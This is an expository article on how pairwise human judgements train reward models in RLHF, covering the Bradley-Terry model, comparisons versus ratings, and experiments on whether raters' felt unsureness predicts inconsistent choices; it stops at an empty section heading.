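# Eliciting Rater Uncertainty Instead of Forced Choices in Reward-Model Training

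## How pairwise judgements train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model first learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. This makes it fluent, but does nothing in particular to make its answers useful or true. Developers would like to train for those qualities directly, but nobody can write them down as a formula for a computer to maximise. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes data on people's preferences as the proxy for that missing formula.

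Raters, often called annotators or labellers in the literature, typically read a prompt and two answers, then click on the better answer. If they cannot choose "equal" or "not sure", the comparison is a forced choice. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these clicks to score any answer, and its scores then guide the language model's training.

### The three steps

In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. They sampled summaries of each post from several sources, including the current model, its starting version and the poster's own summary. Paid raters then compared the summaries in pairs and picked the better one. The team released 64,832 comparisons.

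Then they fitted the reward model. They took a language model, added an output layer that produces a single number, and adjusted the whole so that the summary the rater had picked tended to get the higher number. In the last step the language model wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) made high-scoring summaries more likely. The quantity that PPO maximised was

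R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where x is the post, y the summary, r(x, y) the reward model's score, π(y|x) the probability that the model in training gives to that summary, π₀(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β a number that sets how heavily drift away from the starting model counts against the summary. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty partly because a reward model is a poor guide to text unlike anything in its training data. The method worked well. Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries.

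Two years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same recipe to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the reward model on answers to some 33,000 prompts. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) still present the recipe as the standard framework in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. They also cover newer methods that fit the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

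### From clicks to scores

No rater supplies a score for the reward model to copy. The link from clicks to scores is a statistical assumption, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers to the same prompt, and exp is the exponential function. When the scores are equal, the probability is one half. As r_A rises above r_B, the probability climbs towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly. The function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is called the sigmoid and written σ(z), so the right-hand side is σ(r_A − r_B).

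The Bradley-Terry model is much older than machine learning. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who devised it in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's choices between short video clips. They compare the reward scores to Elo points in chess. The gap between two players' Elo points estimates how often one beats the other, and the gap between two clips' rewards estimates how often people choose one over the other. The standard model doesn't allow ties, because, as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) points out, it makes the probability of B exactly one minus the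 probability of A.

Fitting the scores means making the observed clicks as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison it is

loss = −[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

where y is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if the rater chose B, P is the model's probability for A, and ln is the natural logarithm. Training minimises the average over all comparisons. With a plain click one of the two terms always vanishes, and what remains is −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), the form in which Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues write it. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.9. A click on A then costs 0.105 and a click on B costs 2.303, so a few clicks the wrong way are enough to pull an overconfident score gap back.

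How far they pull it back is easy to work out. Take one pair of answers with 100 labels, 60 of them for A, and write d for r_A − r_B. The average loss is

−0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(d))

and its derivative with respect to d is σ(d) − 0.6. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, at σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Had 90 of the 100 labels favoured A, the same steps would give ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. In general the fitted gap is the logarithm of the odds in the labels.

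| Share of labels for A | Odds for A | Fitted r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.405 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.099 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.197 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.595 |
| 100% | no losses | no finite value |

The last row is a problem because, if every label favours A, widening the gap between the scores always lowers the loss, so the gap grows without limit. Hamilton and colleagues give the condition that prevents this. However one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other at least once. A single pair with unanimous labels doesn't meet this condition, because B has never beaten A.

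The conversion also depends on assumptions about raters' mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however large the true difference. The predicted share for A is then 0.05 + 0.9σ(d), so the same labels imply larger gaps of 0.452 for a 60% share and 2.833 for a 90% share.

### Only differences matter

The formula uses only the difference between r_A and r_B. Scores of 0.405 and 0 predict exactly the same clicks as scores of 100.405 and 100, and no number of comparisons could distinguish the two pairs. Because both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, the added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. The labels therefore don't determine whether a score of 2 on a cookery question means the same quality as a score of 2 on a legal one. In practice, developers pick a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so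 that answers written by their own raters averaged 0.

The arbitrary zero does not affect the third step, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither their order nor their spacing. The spacing does matter, because at the exact optimum of the objective R above, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). Two answers that were equally likely at the start would end up at odds of exp((r_A − r_B)/β). With β = 1, these odds match the label shares, at 1.5 to 1 for the 60/40 pair and 9 to 1 for the 90/10 pair. With β = 0.1, they become about 58 to 1 and about 3.5 billion to 1. Actual training only approximates the optimum, but these figures illustrate how a mild majority among raters can become a near-certainty in the finished model.

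### Most pairs get a single label

The example assumed a hundred labels on one pair for convenience. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast using the formula to rank language models with using it in reward modelling. A public leaderboard ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 for each model on average, which was enough to estimate each model's strength directly. In reward modelling, each answer is typically compared with one other answer, once. N answers therefore give N/2 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each answer takes a number that grows at least as fast as N log N.

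The solution is to compute every score from a shared set of features of the prompt and the answer, instead of fitting each answer's score separately. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues set out, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers that the language model uses internally to represent the text, and the fitting becomes an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Imagine 100 different prompts, each with one blunt answer and one hedged answer. Each pair is labelled once, and the blunt answer is chosen in 60 of them. If bluntness is the only feature available to the reward model, it will fit a gap of 0.405 to all 100 pairs, which corresponds to a 60% probability of choosing the blunt answer, even though the single label on each pair is a 100/0 split. The probability is inferred from pairs with the same features, and it is the same regardless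 of why the 40 labels differ from the 60.

Asking raters to rank more answers at a time does not change this. Ouyang and colleagues showed each rater between four and nine answers to a prompt. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 comparisons, but they all come from one person's ordering, and no pair is judged twice. Comparisons from the same ranking were so closely correlated that when the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they had to process each prompt's comparisons together.

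Ouyang and colleagues found that when two of their training raters judged the same pair, they agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same underlying split, that split would be about 84/16, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.63. But the figure must average over easy pairs and close ones, and it can't be used to tell them apart. Their reward models predicted the choices of raters whose labels they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other raters with 69.6%, which is close to the rate at which two raters agree.

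### Why compare rather than rate

A rater could instead give each answer a mark out of ten. Marks show how far apart the answers are as well as their order, so they can be converted into comparisons. This suggests that marks should be better. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this reasoning in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They ran seven experiments on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, with 100 people in each. Some participants gave numbers, such as the distance between two cities or the age of a person in a photograph. Others saw the same items in pairs and picked the one with the higher value. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups.

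Direct comparison did better than marking in all seven tasks, though the margins varied widely. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% with comparisons and 46% with marks, which is close to chance. For advertising taglines, which have no true ranking, the researchers counted disagreements instead and found 29% with comparisons and 31% with marks. Comparing was also faster in every task. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by first scoring each, as the argument for marks assumes. But a comparison carries one bit of information and a mark can carry several, so comparisons give better final estimates only if their noise is low enough. The researchers recommend a small pilot to check this.

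One problem with ratings is that raters use the scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, reports that one annotator's average on a five-point scale was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and that the share of ratings at the extremes ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons remove the effect of a rater's harshness because the same person judges both items. Agreement improved less than those differences might suggest: annotators' correlations with the consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings.

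Christiano and colleagues gave much the same reason for using comparisons, saying that people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. Their experiment with the two formats shows which target is easier for a network to fit, but it doesn't test human consistency, because a program supplied both the comparisons and the true numerical scores from the simulator. Comparisons did much better on the robot tasks, and neither format won consistently on the Atari games.

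For language models, the choice of format changes the data. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) collected both marks and rankings for the same answers and found that the two implied contradictory preferences in about 60% of cases, although when the marks did pick a winner, they matched the ranking more often than not. This doesn't establish which format is right. In *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues found that most published work favours comparisons, and they knew of only one paper that argues the opposite. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) has since also found comparisons quicker and more consistent between raters. Fageot and colleagues would rather collect both, and in their simulations a mixture beat either format alone when the order of the best items mattered most. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026)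 likewise treats marks as the efficient way to find the contenders and comparisons as the way to order them.

In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer, even when the rater had a finer scale to use. After that reduction, the label y is either 1 or 0. The label is 1 both when a rater saw at once that A was better and when a rater could not decide and clicked on A because the screen required a click. The Bradley-Terry formula does not settle how to interpret these two cases. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each rater's choice is fixed and that chance enters only through which rater gets the pair, but they note that the same formula follows if chance enters in the act of judging instead.

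## Choice noise and felt unsureness defined

Choice noise is chance variation in one rater's choices between the same two answers. A rater who picks one answer today may pick the other next week. An observer can measure this by repeating the comparison, without asking the rater anything else. Felt unsureness is the rater's own sense of not knowing which answer they prefer. It can arise on a single occasion, and others learn of it only if the rater reports it.

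Choice noise and felt unsureness are easy to confuse, because someone who can't decide today may well choose differently tomorrow. Experiments have found that the two tend to occur together, but each can occur without the other. Several other states also look much like unsureness to an observer.

### Three models of choice noise

*On preference imprecision* (Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer, 2015) traces models of noisy choice back to the 1950s and 1960s. The main models differ in where randomness enters the choice.

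The most familiar model combines a fixed utility with a random error. Utility is a number for how much a person values an option. The rater values answer A at u_A and answer B at u_B every time, but a fresh error distorts each value at the moment of judging, and the rater picks whichever total comes out higher:

P(A chosen) = P(u_A + e_A > u_B + e_B) = F(u_A − u_B)

Here e_A and e_B are the errors, and F(z) is the probability that e_B − e_A is less than z. If F is the sigmoid, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with utilities in place of reward scores. The rater's choices are noisiest when the utilities are equal and become less noisy as the gap widens.

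Economists call an occasional accidental choice a tremble. The rater knows which answer is better and means to choose it, but with a small probability ε their attention lapses and they click at random. Half of those random clicks still pick the better answer, so the rater chooses it with probability 1 − ε/2, whether the difference is large or small. Christiano and colleagues assumed that some of their raters' answers were random, so they combined the sigmoid with a tremble of 10%.

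In a random-preference model, the rater's priorities change from one occasion to the next, but the rater always chooses without error according to their current priorities. For example, a rater might care mostly about accuracy on Monday and tone on Tuesday.

An invented example shows how much the models' predictions can differ. A user asks whether a short story is ready to send to magazines, and the rater scores four possible replies out of ten for accuracy and kindness. A kind reply gets 5 and 8, a blunt one 8 and 4, an improved version of the kind reply 6 and 8, and a poor reply 2 and 3. The utility of a reply is w × accuracy + (1 − w) × kindness. In the fixed-utility and tremble models, w is always 0.5, so the utilities are 6.5, 6, 7 and 2.5. In the random-preference model, w is drawn uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7 each time.

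| Model | Kind chosen over blunt | Improved chosen over kind | Kind chosen over poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed utility plus error (sigmoid) | 62% | 62% | 98% |
| Tremble of 10% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Random preference | 68% | 100% | 100% |

The kind reply beats the blunt one by 0.5, and the improved reply beats the kind one by 0.5, so the fixed-utility model gives both pairs the same split. That split is hard to believe for the second pair, because the improved reply is more accurate and just as kind. A rater whose only inconsistency is shifting priorities would never prefer the original kind reply. The tremble model has the opposite weakness, because it allows as many mistakes on an easy pair as on a close one. Real raters probably show all three kinds of noise at once.

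If a rater independently chooses the same reply with probability p each time, two of their choices will match with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 62%, the rater repeats their own choice only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from tossing a coin, but when p is 95%, they repeat it about 90% of the time.

None of these formulas has a term for what the rater would report about their state of mind. A rater whose priorities shift has a definite preference each time and may feel entirely sure of it.

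### Reports of unsureness

Cubitt and colleagues let participants report unsureness directly when comparing a lottery with a list of guaranteed sums of money. For each sum, participants could say that they were sure they preferred the lottery, that they were sure they preferred the money, or that they were unsure ("I'm not sure about my preference"). One lottery paid £35 with a 60% chance and £17 otherwise, and its list ran from £17 to £35 in steps of 50p.

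The researchers illustrate the format with an imaginary participant who is sure of preferring the lottery to any sum up to £23 and sure of preferring the money from £27 upwards. The participant is unsure from £23.50 to £26.50, a range called the imprecision interval, which is £3 wide here. The participant must also draw a line where they would switch from the lottery to the money, because the experimenters pay out on a randomly chosen row and need a choice for every row. The line falls just above £24, so Cubitt and colleagues take £24 as the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the person values as much as the lottery. The completed sheet records a forced choice for every row and which of those choices the person felt unsure about.

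Someone can be unsure and still lean one way. Cubitt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Butler and Loomes in which participants could answer that they definitely preferred one of two lotteries, or that they thought they preferred it but weren't sure. Cubitt and colleagues merged the two unsure answers, one for each lottery, into a single category because they wanted people to mark the whole range at once.

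The size of an interval also depends on the scale. Butler and Loomes found different patterns of imprecision when people valued lotteries in money than when they valued them in probabilities. The £3 in the example therefore reflects both the lottery and the use of money to value it.

These self-reports may be unreliable because participants aren't paid for accuracy. Experimenters can reward people for choosing as they really prefer, but Cubitt and colleagues saw no obvious way to reward an accurate report of unsureness. A participant who guesses the purpose of the experiment might try to help by marking a little unsureness on either side of a perfectly precise value. The researchers therefore tested whether the intervals varied sensibly with the lotteries and stayed stable when people repeated the task. The intervals did both, which is some reassurance, but participants who were trying to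 help could also have answered consistently.

It is less clear what people mean when they say they are unsure. Cubitt and colleagues consider two possibilities without choosing between them. People may have some awareness of their own variability, so that "not sure" amounts to a forecast that they would choose differently if they saw the same row again. Or they may lack good enough reasons for either choice. To make the second idea plausible, Cubitt and colleagues imagine asking two people in December 2014 whether François Hollande is President of France. One remembers his election and thinks they would have heard if he had fallen from power, so they are sure. The other dimly recalls the name but can't say whether he is president or prime minister, or even whether he is French or Dutch. This person is unsure because they know so little, and it seems strained to explain their unsureness as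 a prediction about how they would answer next time. Cubitt and colleagues add that unsureness about a preference need not work the same way as unsureness about a fact.

### How each occurs without the other

A rater can choose inconsistently without ever feeling unsure. Suppose a rater sees the same two answers to a question about a medicine three times. Answer A is "You should not take this with alcohol", and answer B vaguely suggests asking a pharmacist. The rater knows that A is correct and picks it the first time. The second time, they skim past the word "not", mistake A for dangerous advice, and pick B. The third time, they read properly and pick A again. More careful reading would remove this noise, but an "I'm not sure" button would not, because this rater would never press it.

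A rater who can't tell which of two cover letters is better might have a private rule of picking the longer one. If the same pair comes up twenty times, the rater will pick the longer letter every time, despite being unsure each time. An analyst who fitted the fixed-utility model to those twenty choices would infer a very large gap between the letters.

The rule strongly affects the clicks. If the rater's habit were to pick the letter on the left, and the software shuffled the positions each time, their choices would split about evenly between the letters. The rater would feel just as unsure as before, but their measured noise would go from none to the maximum. Such habits also affect training labels, since the reward model is trained only on the clicks.

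The cover-letter case is a problem for the idea that feeling unsure means predicting that one's own choices would vary. The rater knows the rule and can predict every future click, so on that account they should feel sure. One could reply that they are thinking of what they would choose without the rule. But they would then have to judge the letters on their merits, and they lack reasons to prefer one over the other. That lack of reasons seems to explain their unsureness better.

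Lottery experiments allow the same combination. A participant in Cubitt and colleagues' procedure could mark the same £3 interval in two sessions and draw the switching line at the same place both times. Their certainty equivalent would show no noise, even though they were unsure on seven rows of the list.

### Indifference, weak preference, missing facts and disagreement

Indifference is a settled judgement that two options are equally good. If two answers differ only in whether they open with "Hello" or "Hi", a rater may be certain that neither is better. When forced to choose, they might pick either, and their choices might look as noisy as an unsure rater's. A 1987 experiment by Cohen and others, which Cubitt and colleagues cite, let people report definite indifference and uncertainty about their preference as separate answers. But the analysis then combined the two ranges into one "indecision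 interval" and took its midpoint as the certainty equivalent, so the distinction did not affect the estimate.

Having a weak preference means thinking one option is only slightly better, which is different from being unsure whether it is better at all. A rater who sees two answers that are identical except for a spelling mistake in one can be completely sure that the clean one is better and also think that the difference hardly matters. Conversely, someone comparing two replies to a message about a bereavement may feel that the right reply would be far better than the wrong one, but not know which is which. The fixed-utility model uses the same number, u_A − u_B, for both the size of the preference and the consistency of choice. If the rater picks the clean answer every time, the model can represent this only as a large gap, even though the rater considers the gap trivial.

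Missing facts are a more ordinary reason for not knowing what to click. Suppose a rater wants the answer with the correct date for a treaty but doesn't know the date. Looking it up would settle the choice. One way to tell this apart from unsureness about preference is to ask whether the doubt would remain if the rater had all the relevant information. Lotteries are useful for studying unsureness partly because the sheet lists every prize and probability, so the participant has no further facts about the gamble to look up. With model answers, both kinds of doubt can arise in the same comparison, and a rater who reports being "not sure" may mean either.

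Disagreement is a property of a group. If 60 raters prefer the blunt reply and 40 prefer the kind one, all 100 may be sure, and each may make the same choice again next week. Ouyang and colleagues' figure of 72.6% agreement between two raters therefore can't show how noisy or unsure either of them was. Agreement doesn't show that raters are sure, either. If every rater in a team were unsure about a pair and fell back on the longer answer, the labels would be unanimous.

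### The small-improvement test

Incomparability is harder to separate from the rest. Two options are incomparable if no ranking holds between them, not even a ranking as equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (latest revision by Andersson and Hsieh, 2025) sets out the general form of a test philosophers use to rule out equality. In the best-known example, the philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong too. The version of the argument that deals with preferences, which is the one that matters for raters, is older. The statistician Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

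We can run the test on the two replies to the writer of the short story. Suppose the rater thinks neither the kind reply nor the blunt one is better overall.

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the two replies are equally good.
2. Change the kind reply slightly for the better, for instance by correcting one wrong detail about a magazine's word limit. Check that the rater prefers the new version to the old one.
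3. If the old version was exactly as good as the blunt reply, and the new version is better than the old, then the new version must be better than the blunt reply.
4. Ask the rater to compare the new version with the blunt reply. If they still don't find it better, the supposition in step 1 was false.

Correcting a detail in either the "Hello" or the "Hi" answer would settle the choice between them at once. A similar correction may well not settle the choice between the kind and blunt replies, because the rater would still have to weigh kindness against accuracy.

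Each row of Cubitt and colleagues' list adds 50p to the sure sum, so the list can be read as the same test repeated many times. Because everyone prefers more money to less, a person who was indifferent on one row would prefer the sure sum on the next. The imaginary participant is still unsure after six such increases, from £23.50 to £26.50. A wide imprecision interval is therefore hard to explain as indifference, at least for someone who notices the difference between the sums.

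A comparison also needs a stated respect in which the things are compared. The general form of the argument compares A and B "with respect to V", where V stands for the relevant considerations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think a comparison makes no sense without one. With respect to accuracy, the blunt reply is better, and the rater has no reason to be unsure. Raters can become unsure when they have to judge which reply is better overall and decide for themselves how much kindness should count. A developer can remove much of this unsureness by telling raters to put accuracy first, but the developer is then making the trade-off for them.

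Passing the test shows only that the options are not equal, and philosophers disagree about whether and how they compare. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sorts the usual responses by what they imply about the claim that one option is better or the two are equal. Some philosophers think the claim is true but we can't tell which part of it holds. Those who believe in incomparability think it is false, and that even someone who knew everything would find no ranking. Others think it is neither true nor false, because "better" is vague and has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, argues that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

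Chang proposes a fourth relation, "on a par". In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their creativity is too different in kind for them to be exactly equal. But she argues that they can still be compared. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks that one small step in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. One could likewise make the kind reply worse in small steps until any rater would choose the blunt one. Critics dispute the principle about small steps, on which the argument depends.

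Raters don't need to settle this debate, but it shows why incomparability and felt unsureness must stay separate. Incomparability and parity describe how the options relate to each other, whereas unsureness is a state of the person comparing them. Someone who has read Chang may be entirely sure that the kind and blunt replies are on a par, and a forced choice would still have no right answer for them. On the first view Chang lists, a rater can be deeply unsure about a pair in which one answer really is better. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang calls these cases of ignorance and separates them from the hard cases that interest her. Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, defines two options as on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. If he is right, two raters who confidently pick opposite answers may both be reasonable, and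 neither label is a mistake.

The test also has a practical weakness. A rater may not notice that a small improvement has made one answer better, especially when the two answers differ in many ways. Clicks alone would not reveal the difference without many repetitions. Under the fixed-utility model with a sigmoid, suppose two answers start out equal and an improvement adds 0.1 to the utility of one. The rater's chance of choosing it rises from 50% to 52.5%, and it would take about 1,600 repetitions for that shift to reach two standard errors. The test relies on people's considered judgements, and if those are too coarse, an apparent failure of equality may only mean that the rater missed a small difference.

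### Imprecision defined by repeated choices

The phrase "preference imprecision" covers many of these states. Bayrak and Hey (2020), in *Understanding Preference Imprecision*, surveyed the literature because the term seemed to mean different things to different people. They found writers using it alongside vagueness, incompleteness, randomness, unsureness, indecisiveness and thick indifference curves, and they note that some of these are theoretical constructs and others are empirical. Incompleteness, the counterpart of incomparability in preferences, means that a person's ranking has gaps. An indifference curve normally joins options that a person values equally, and it is thin because any improvement moves the person off it. A thick one is a band in which small improvements make no difference. Randomness is closest to choice noise, and unsureness is the feeling that Cubitt and colleagues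 asked about. A theorist who draws a thick curve and an experimenter who counts "not sure" answers may both write about imprecision without measuring or assuming the same thing.

*The Physics of Preference* (Maksymov and Pogrebna, 2023) defines imprecision by behaviour alone. A person chooses between the same lottery and a rising series of sure sums, and repeats every choice several times. They always take the lottery when the sum is low and always take the money when it is high. The imprecision interval is the range in between, where they sometimes take one and sometimes the other. The paper cites Butler and Loomes among the studies that record such intervals, although that experiment drew its boundaries from people's reports of being unsure, so the two definitions already share a name and some of their literature.

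Maksymov and Pogrebna present data from five lotteries, which students at the University of Warwick compared with sure sums. Each student made every choice four times.

| Lottery | Sure sums offered | Participants | Share showing an imprecision interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of £40 | £16 to £36 | 81 | 73% |
| 30% chance of £40 | £4 to £12 | 101 | 73% |
| 70% chance of £15 | £4 to £12 | 101 | 90% |
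| 80% chance of £12 | £3 to £11 | 184 | 98% |
| 25% chance of £15 | £3 to £11 | 184 | 93% |

These high shares are good evidence that most people choose inconsistently somewhere on such a list, but weaker evidence that most people have imprecise preferences. With nine sums and four repetitions, a participant makes 36 choices. Someone with perfectly precise preferences who accidentally picks the wrong option 2% of the time has a 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%, chance of at least one slip. With a slip rate of 5%, the chance is about 84%. If one inconsistent row is enough to count as an interval, slips alone could account for a good part of the shares in the table. The position of the inconsistent rows would help distinguish slips from imprecise preferences, since slips should fall anywhere on the list, while a real interval should form a block around the point where the person switches.

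Four repetitions can also hide imprecision. A person who takes the lottery 90% of the time on some row will make the same choice all four times in about 66% of cases, and so will look settled. The measured edges of an interval therefore depend on how often the experimenter repeats the question.

*The Physics of Preference* mainly proposes an unusual model of such data. In certain tiny magnetic devices, a strong enough electric current reverses the direction of magnetisation. A graph of that reversal is an S-shaped curve, much like the curve showing how often people keep the lottery as the sure sum rises. Maksymov and Pogrebna use the strength of the current to represent the sum of money and adjust the external magnetic field until the curves resemble each other. They call the model phenomenological, meaning that it reproduces the shape of the data without necessarily explaining its origin,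 and they accept that it can't capture the full complexity of thought.

The fit is not strong evidence for the model. Maksymov and Pogrebna suggest that the model, or some modification of it, should be able to approximate any decision process that a continuous function can represent. In a second study, they compared the model with the decisions of 78 people who played a game based on the television show *Deal or No Deal* and chose whether to keep or swap their boxes. To match the 13 points on the curve of these decisions, they set the magnetic field separately for each point, which would let a model match almost any curve. The behavioural definition doesn't depend on the physics, so it can be judged separately.

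Measuring choice noise has several advantages. It doesn't rely on self-reports, so people can't inflate their imprecision just by ticking a box. The experimenter can pay for every choice. The result is a set of probabilities, which the Bradley-Terry model already uses to describe raters. It also doesn't matter if one person uses "sure" only for near-certainty while another uses it for a mild leaning.

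One drawback of this definition is that it requires repeated choices. Cubitt and colleagues point out that asking for an interval once is much easier than putting people through repeated paid valuations, and in reward modelling most pairs get only one label. A more serious problem is that the definition misclassifies some people. The rater who misread the medicine answer would count as having an imprecise preference, and the rater who always picked the longer cover letter would count as having a precise one. Someone who is indifferent and alternates for variety, or who randomises deliberately, would look the same as someone who agonises and picks a different answer each time. A developer would want to respond to these raters differently, for example with clearer formatting for the one who misread and an "equal" button for the indifferent one.

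Researchers also want to know whether people with imprecise preferences choose inconsistently. If imprecision just is variation in repeated choices, the answer is yes by definition, and no experiment could test it. Cubitt and colleagues could investigate the connection only because they measured people's reports and the changes in their valuations separately.

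## Experiments on whether unsure people choose less consistently

Cubitt and colleagues asked people to value the same lotteries twice and to mark where they felt unsure each time. This let them check whether people who reported being more unsure also changed their valuations more. They ran the experiment with 82 participants at the University of Nottingham and excluded three whose answers they couldn't interpret.

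For each lottery, participants filled in a response table, the list of sure sums described earlier, which ran from the lottery's lowest prize to its highest. They first marked the rows where they were sure of their choice, then any unsure rows in the middle column, and last the point where they switched between choosing the lottery and taking the money.

Payment depended only on the switch point, so participants could lose money by choosing it carelessly but not by marking the middle column carelessly. The researchers considered settling the unsure rows by coin toss but decided against it, because people who like or dislike leaving things to chance would then have had a reason to report more or less uncertainty than they felt.

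The experiment used 33 lotteries, each with two or three possible prizes of up to £40, and repeated 14 of them. That made 47 tables, too many for one person, so each participant saw only some of the lotteries. Participants completed two booklets, with about 15 minutes of unrelated tasks in between, and the repeats came at the end of the second.

On average, 87% of participants marked an interval, and the share ranged from 61% to 100% depending on the lottery. Participants varied widely, from one who marked no unsureness at all to one whose intervals averaged more than £9 wide. Repeating a lottery barely changed how unsure people were. The average width rose for seven of the repeated lotteries and fell for the other seven, and the overall change was about 0.5%.

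The switch points give some idea of what unsure people do when they have to choose. For 11 of the 33 lotteries, the average certainty equivalent differed significantly from the average midpoint of the interval, and in ten of those it was lower. In those ten, participants tended to choose cautiously, taking the sure money on more than half of the rows where they felt unsure.

### Noise in averages and in individuals

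Cubitt and colleagues measured noise by how much a person's certainty equivalent changed between the first table and the second. They compared this noise with interval width in two ways, and the link looked far stronger in one comparison than in the other.

One comparison treated each of the 14 repeated lotteries as a single data point. For each lottery, the researchers calculated the average interval width and measured noise as the standard deviation, across participants, of the change in certainty equivalent. Average width accounted for 82% of the variance in noise across lotteries (R² = 0.82). The share of people who reported being unsure about a lottery also correlated with the share who changed their valuation of it (r = 0.66).

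The other comparison used 538 pairs of tables, each pair from the same person and the same lottery. The researchers fitted a regression that predicted the size of the change from the width of the interval, holding the lottery's prizes and probabilities constant. Each extra £1 of width was associated with a change about 11p larger. The whole regression, including the lottery's features, explained only about 10% of the variance.

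The rows were 50p apart, so an extra £1 of width means two more rows marked "not sure", and an extra 11p of change means that the person's choice reverses on about 0.22 more rows. Each extra reversed choice therefore went with roughly nine extra unsure rows.

The two results differ partly because about 40 people valued each lottery, and averaging their valuations cancels out most of their individual quirks. The design of the tables also strengthens the link between wide intervals and large changes in valuation across lotteries. One repeated lottery paid either £18 or £14, so its table covered only £4, and nobody could mark an interval wider than that or change their valuation by more. Another paid £30 or nothing, which left far more room for both. The range of prizes can therefore make wide intervals and large changes occur together even if neither causes the other, so the researchers held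 the range constant in the second comparison.

A low R² is also to be expected when each person values a lottery only twice. Someone whose valuations usually wander by £2 may happen to give the same figure both times. Suppose that every person's changes followed a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation exactly proportional to the width of their interval. The share of the variance in the size of single changes that width could explain would then be

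(2/π)c² / (c² + 1 − 2/π)

where c is the standard deviation of the widths divided by their mean. For a typical lottery in this experiment c was about 0.6, which gives 32%. Even a perfect link between unsureness and noise would therefore leave two thirds of the variance unexplained, and the 10% should be judged against that ceiling.

The slope of 11p is better evidence that the link is weak. If the intervals marked the range in which 95% of a person's repeated valuations would fall, the same assumptions imply that each extra £1 of width should go with about 29p of extra change. The slope's 95% confidence interval, about 2p to 21p, is entirely below that. Errors in marking the intervals would lower the slope, so the true link may be somewhat stronger. But the figures don't fit the idea that people who say they are unsure accurately forecast their own variability.

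The comparison between lotteries supports using a group's reports to find the questions on which answers will be noisy. It provides little information about which members of the group will be noisy, and the individual regression predicts that only weakly. The regression also pools different people and different lotteries, so the 11p could arise because some people are both less sure and less consistent in general. It doesn't establish that one person is less consistent on the lotteries where they feel less sure, which is what someone would need to know to give less weight to a rater's unsure clicks.

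### Choosing differently on purpose

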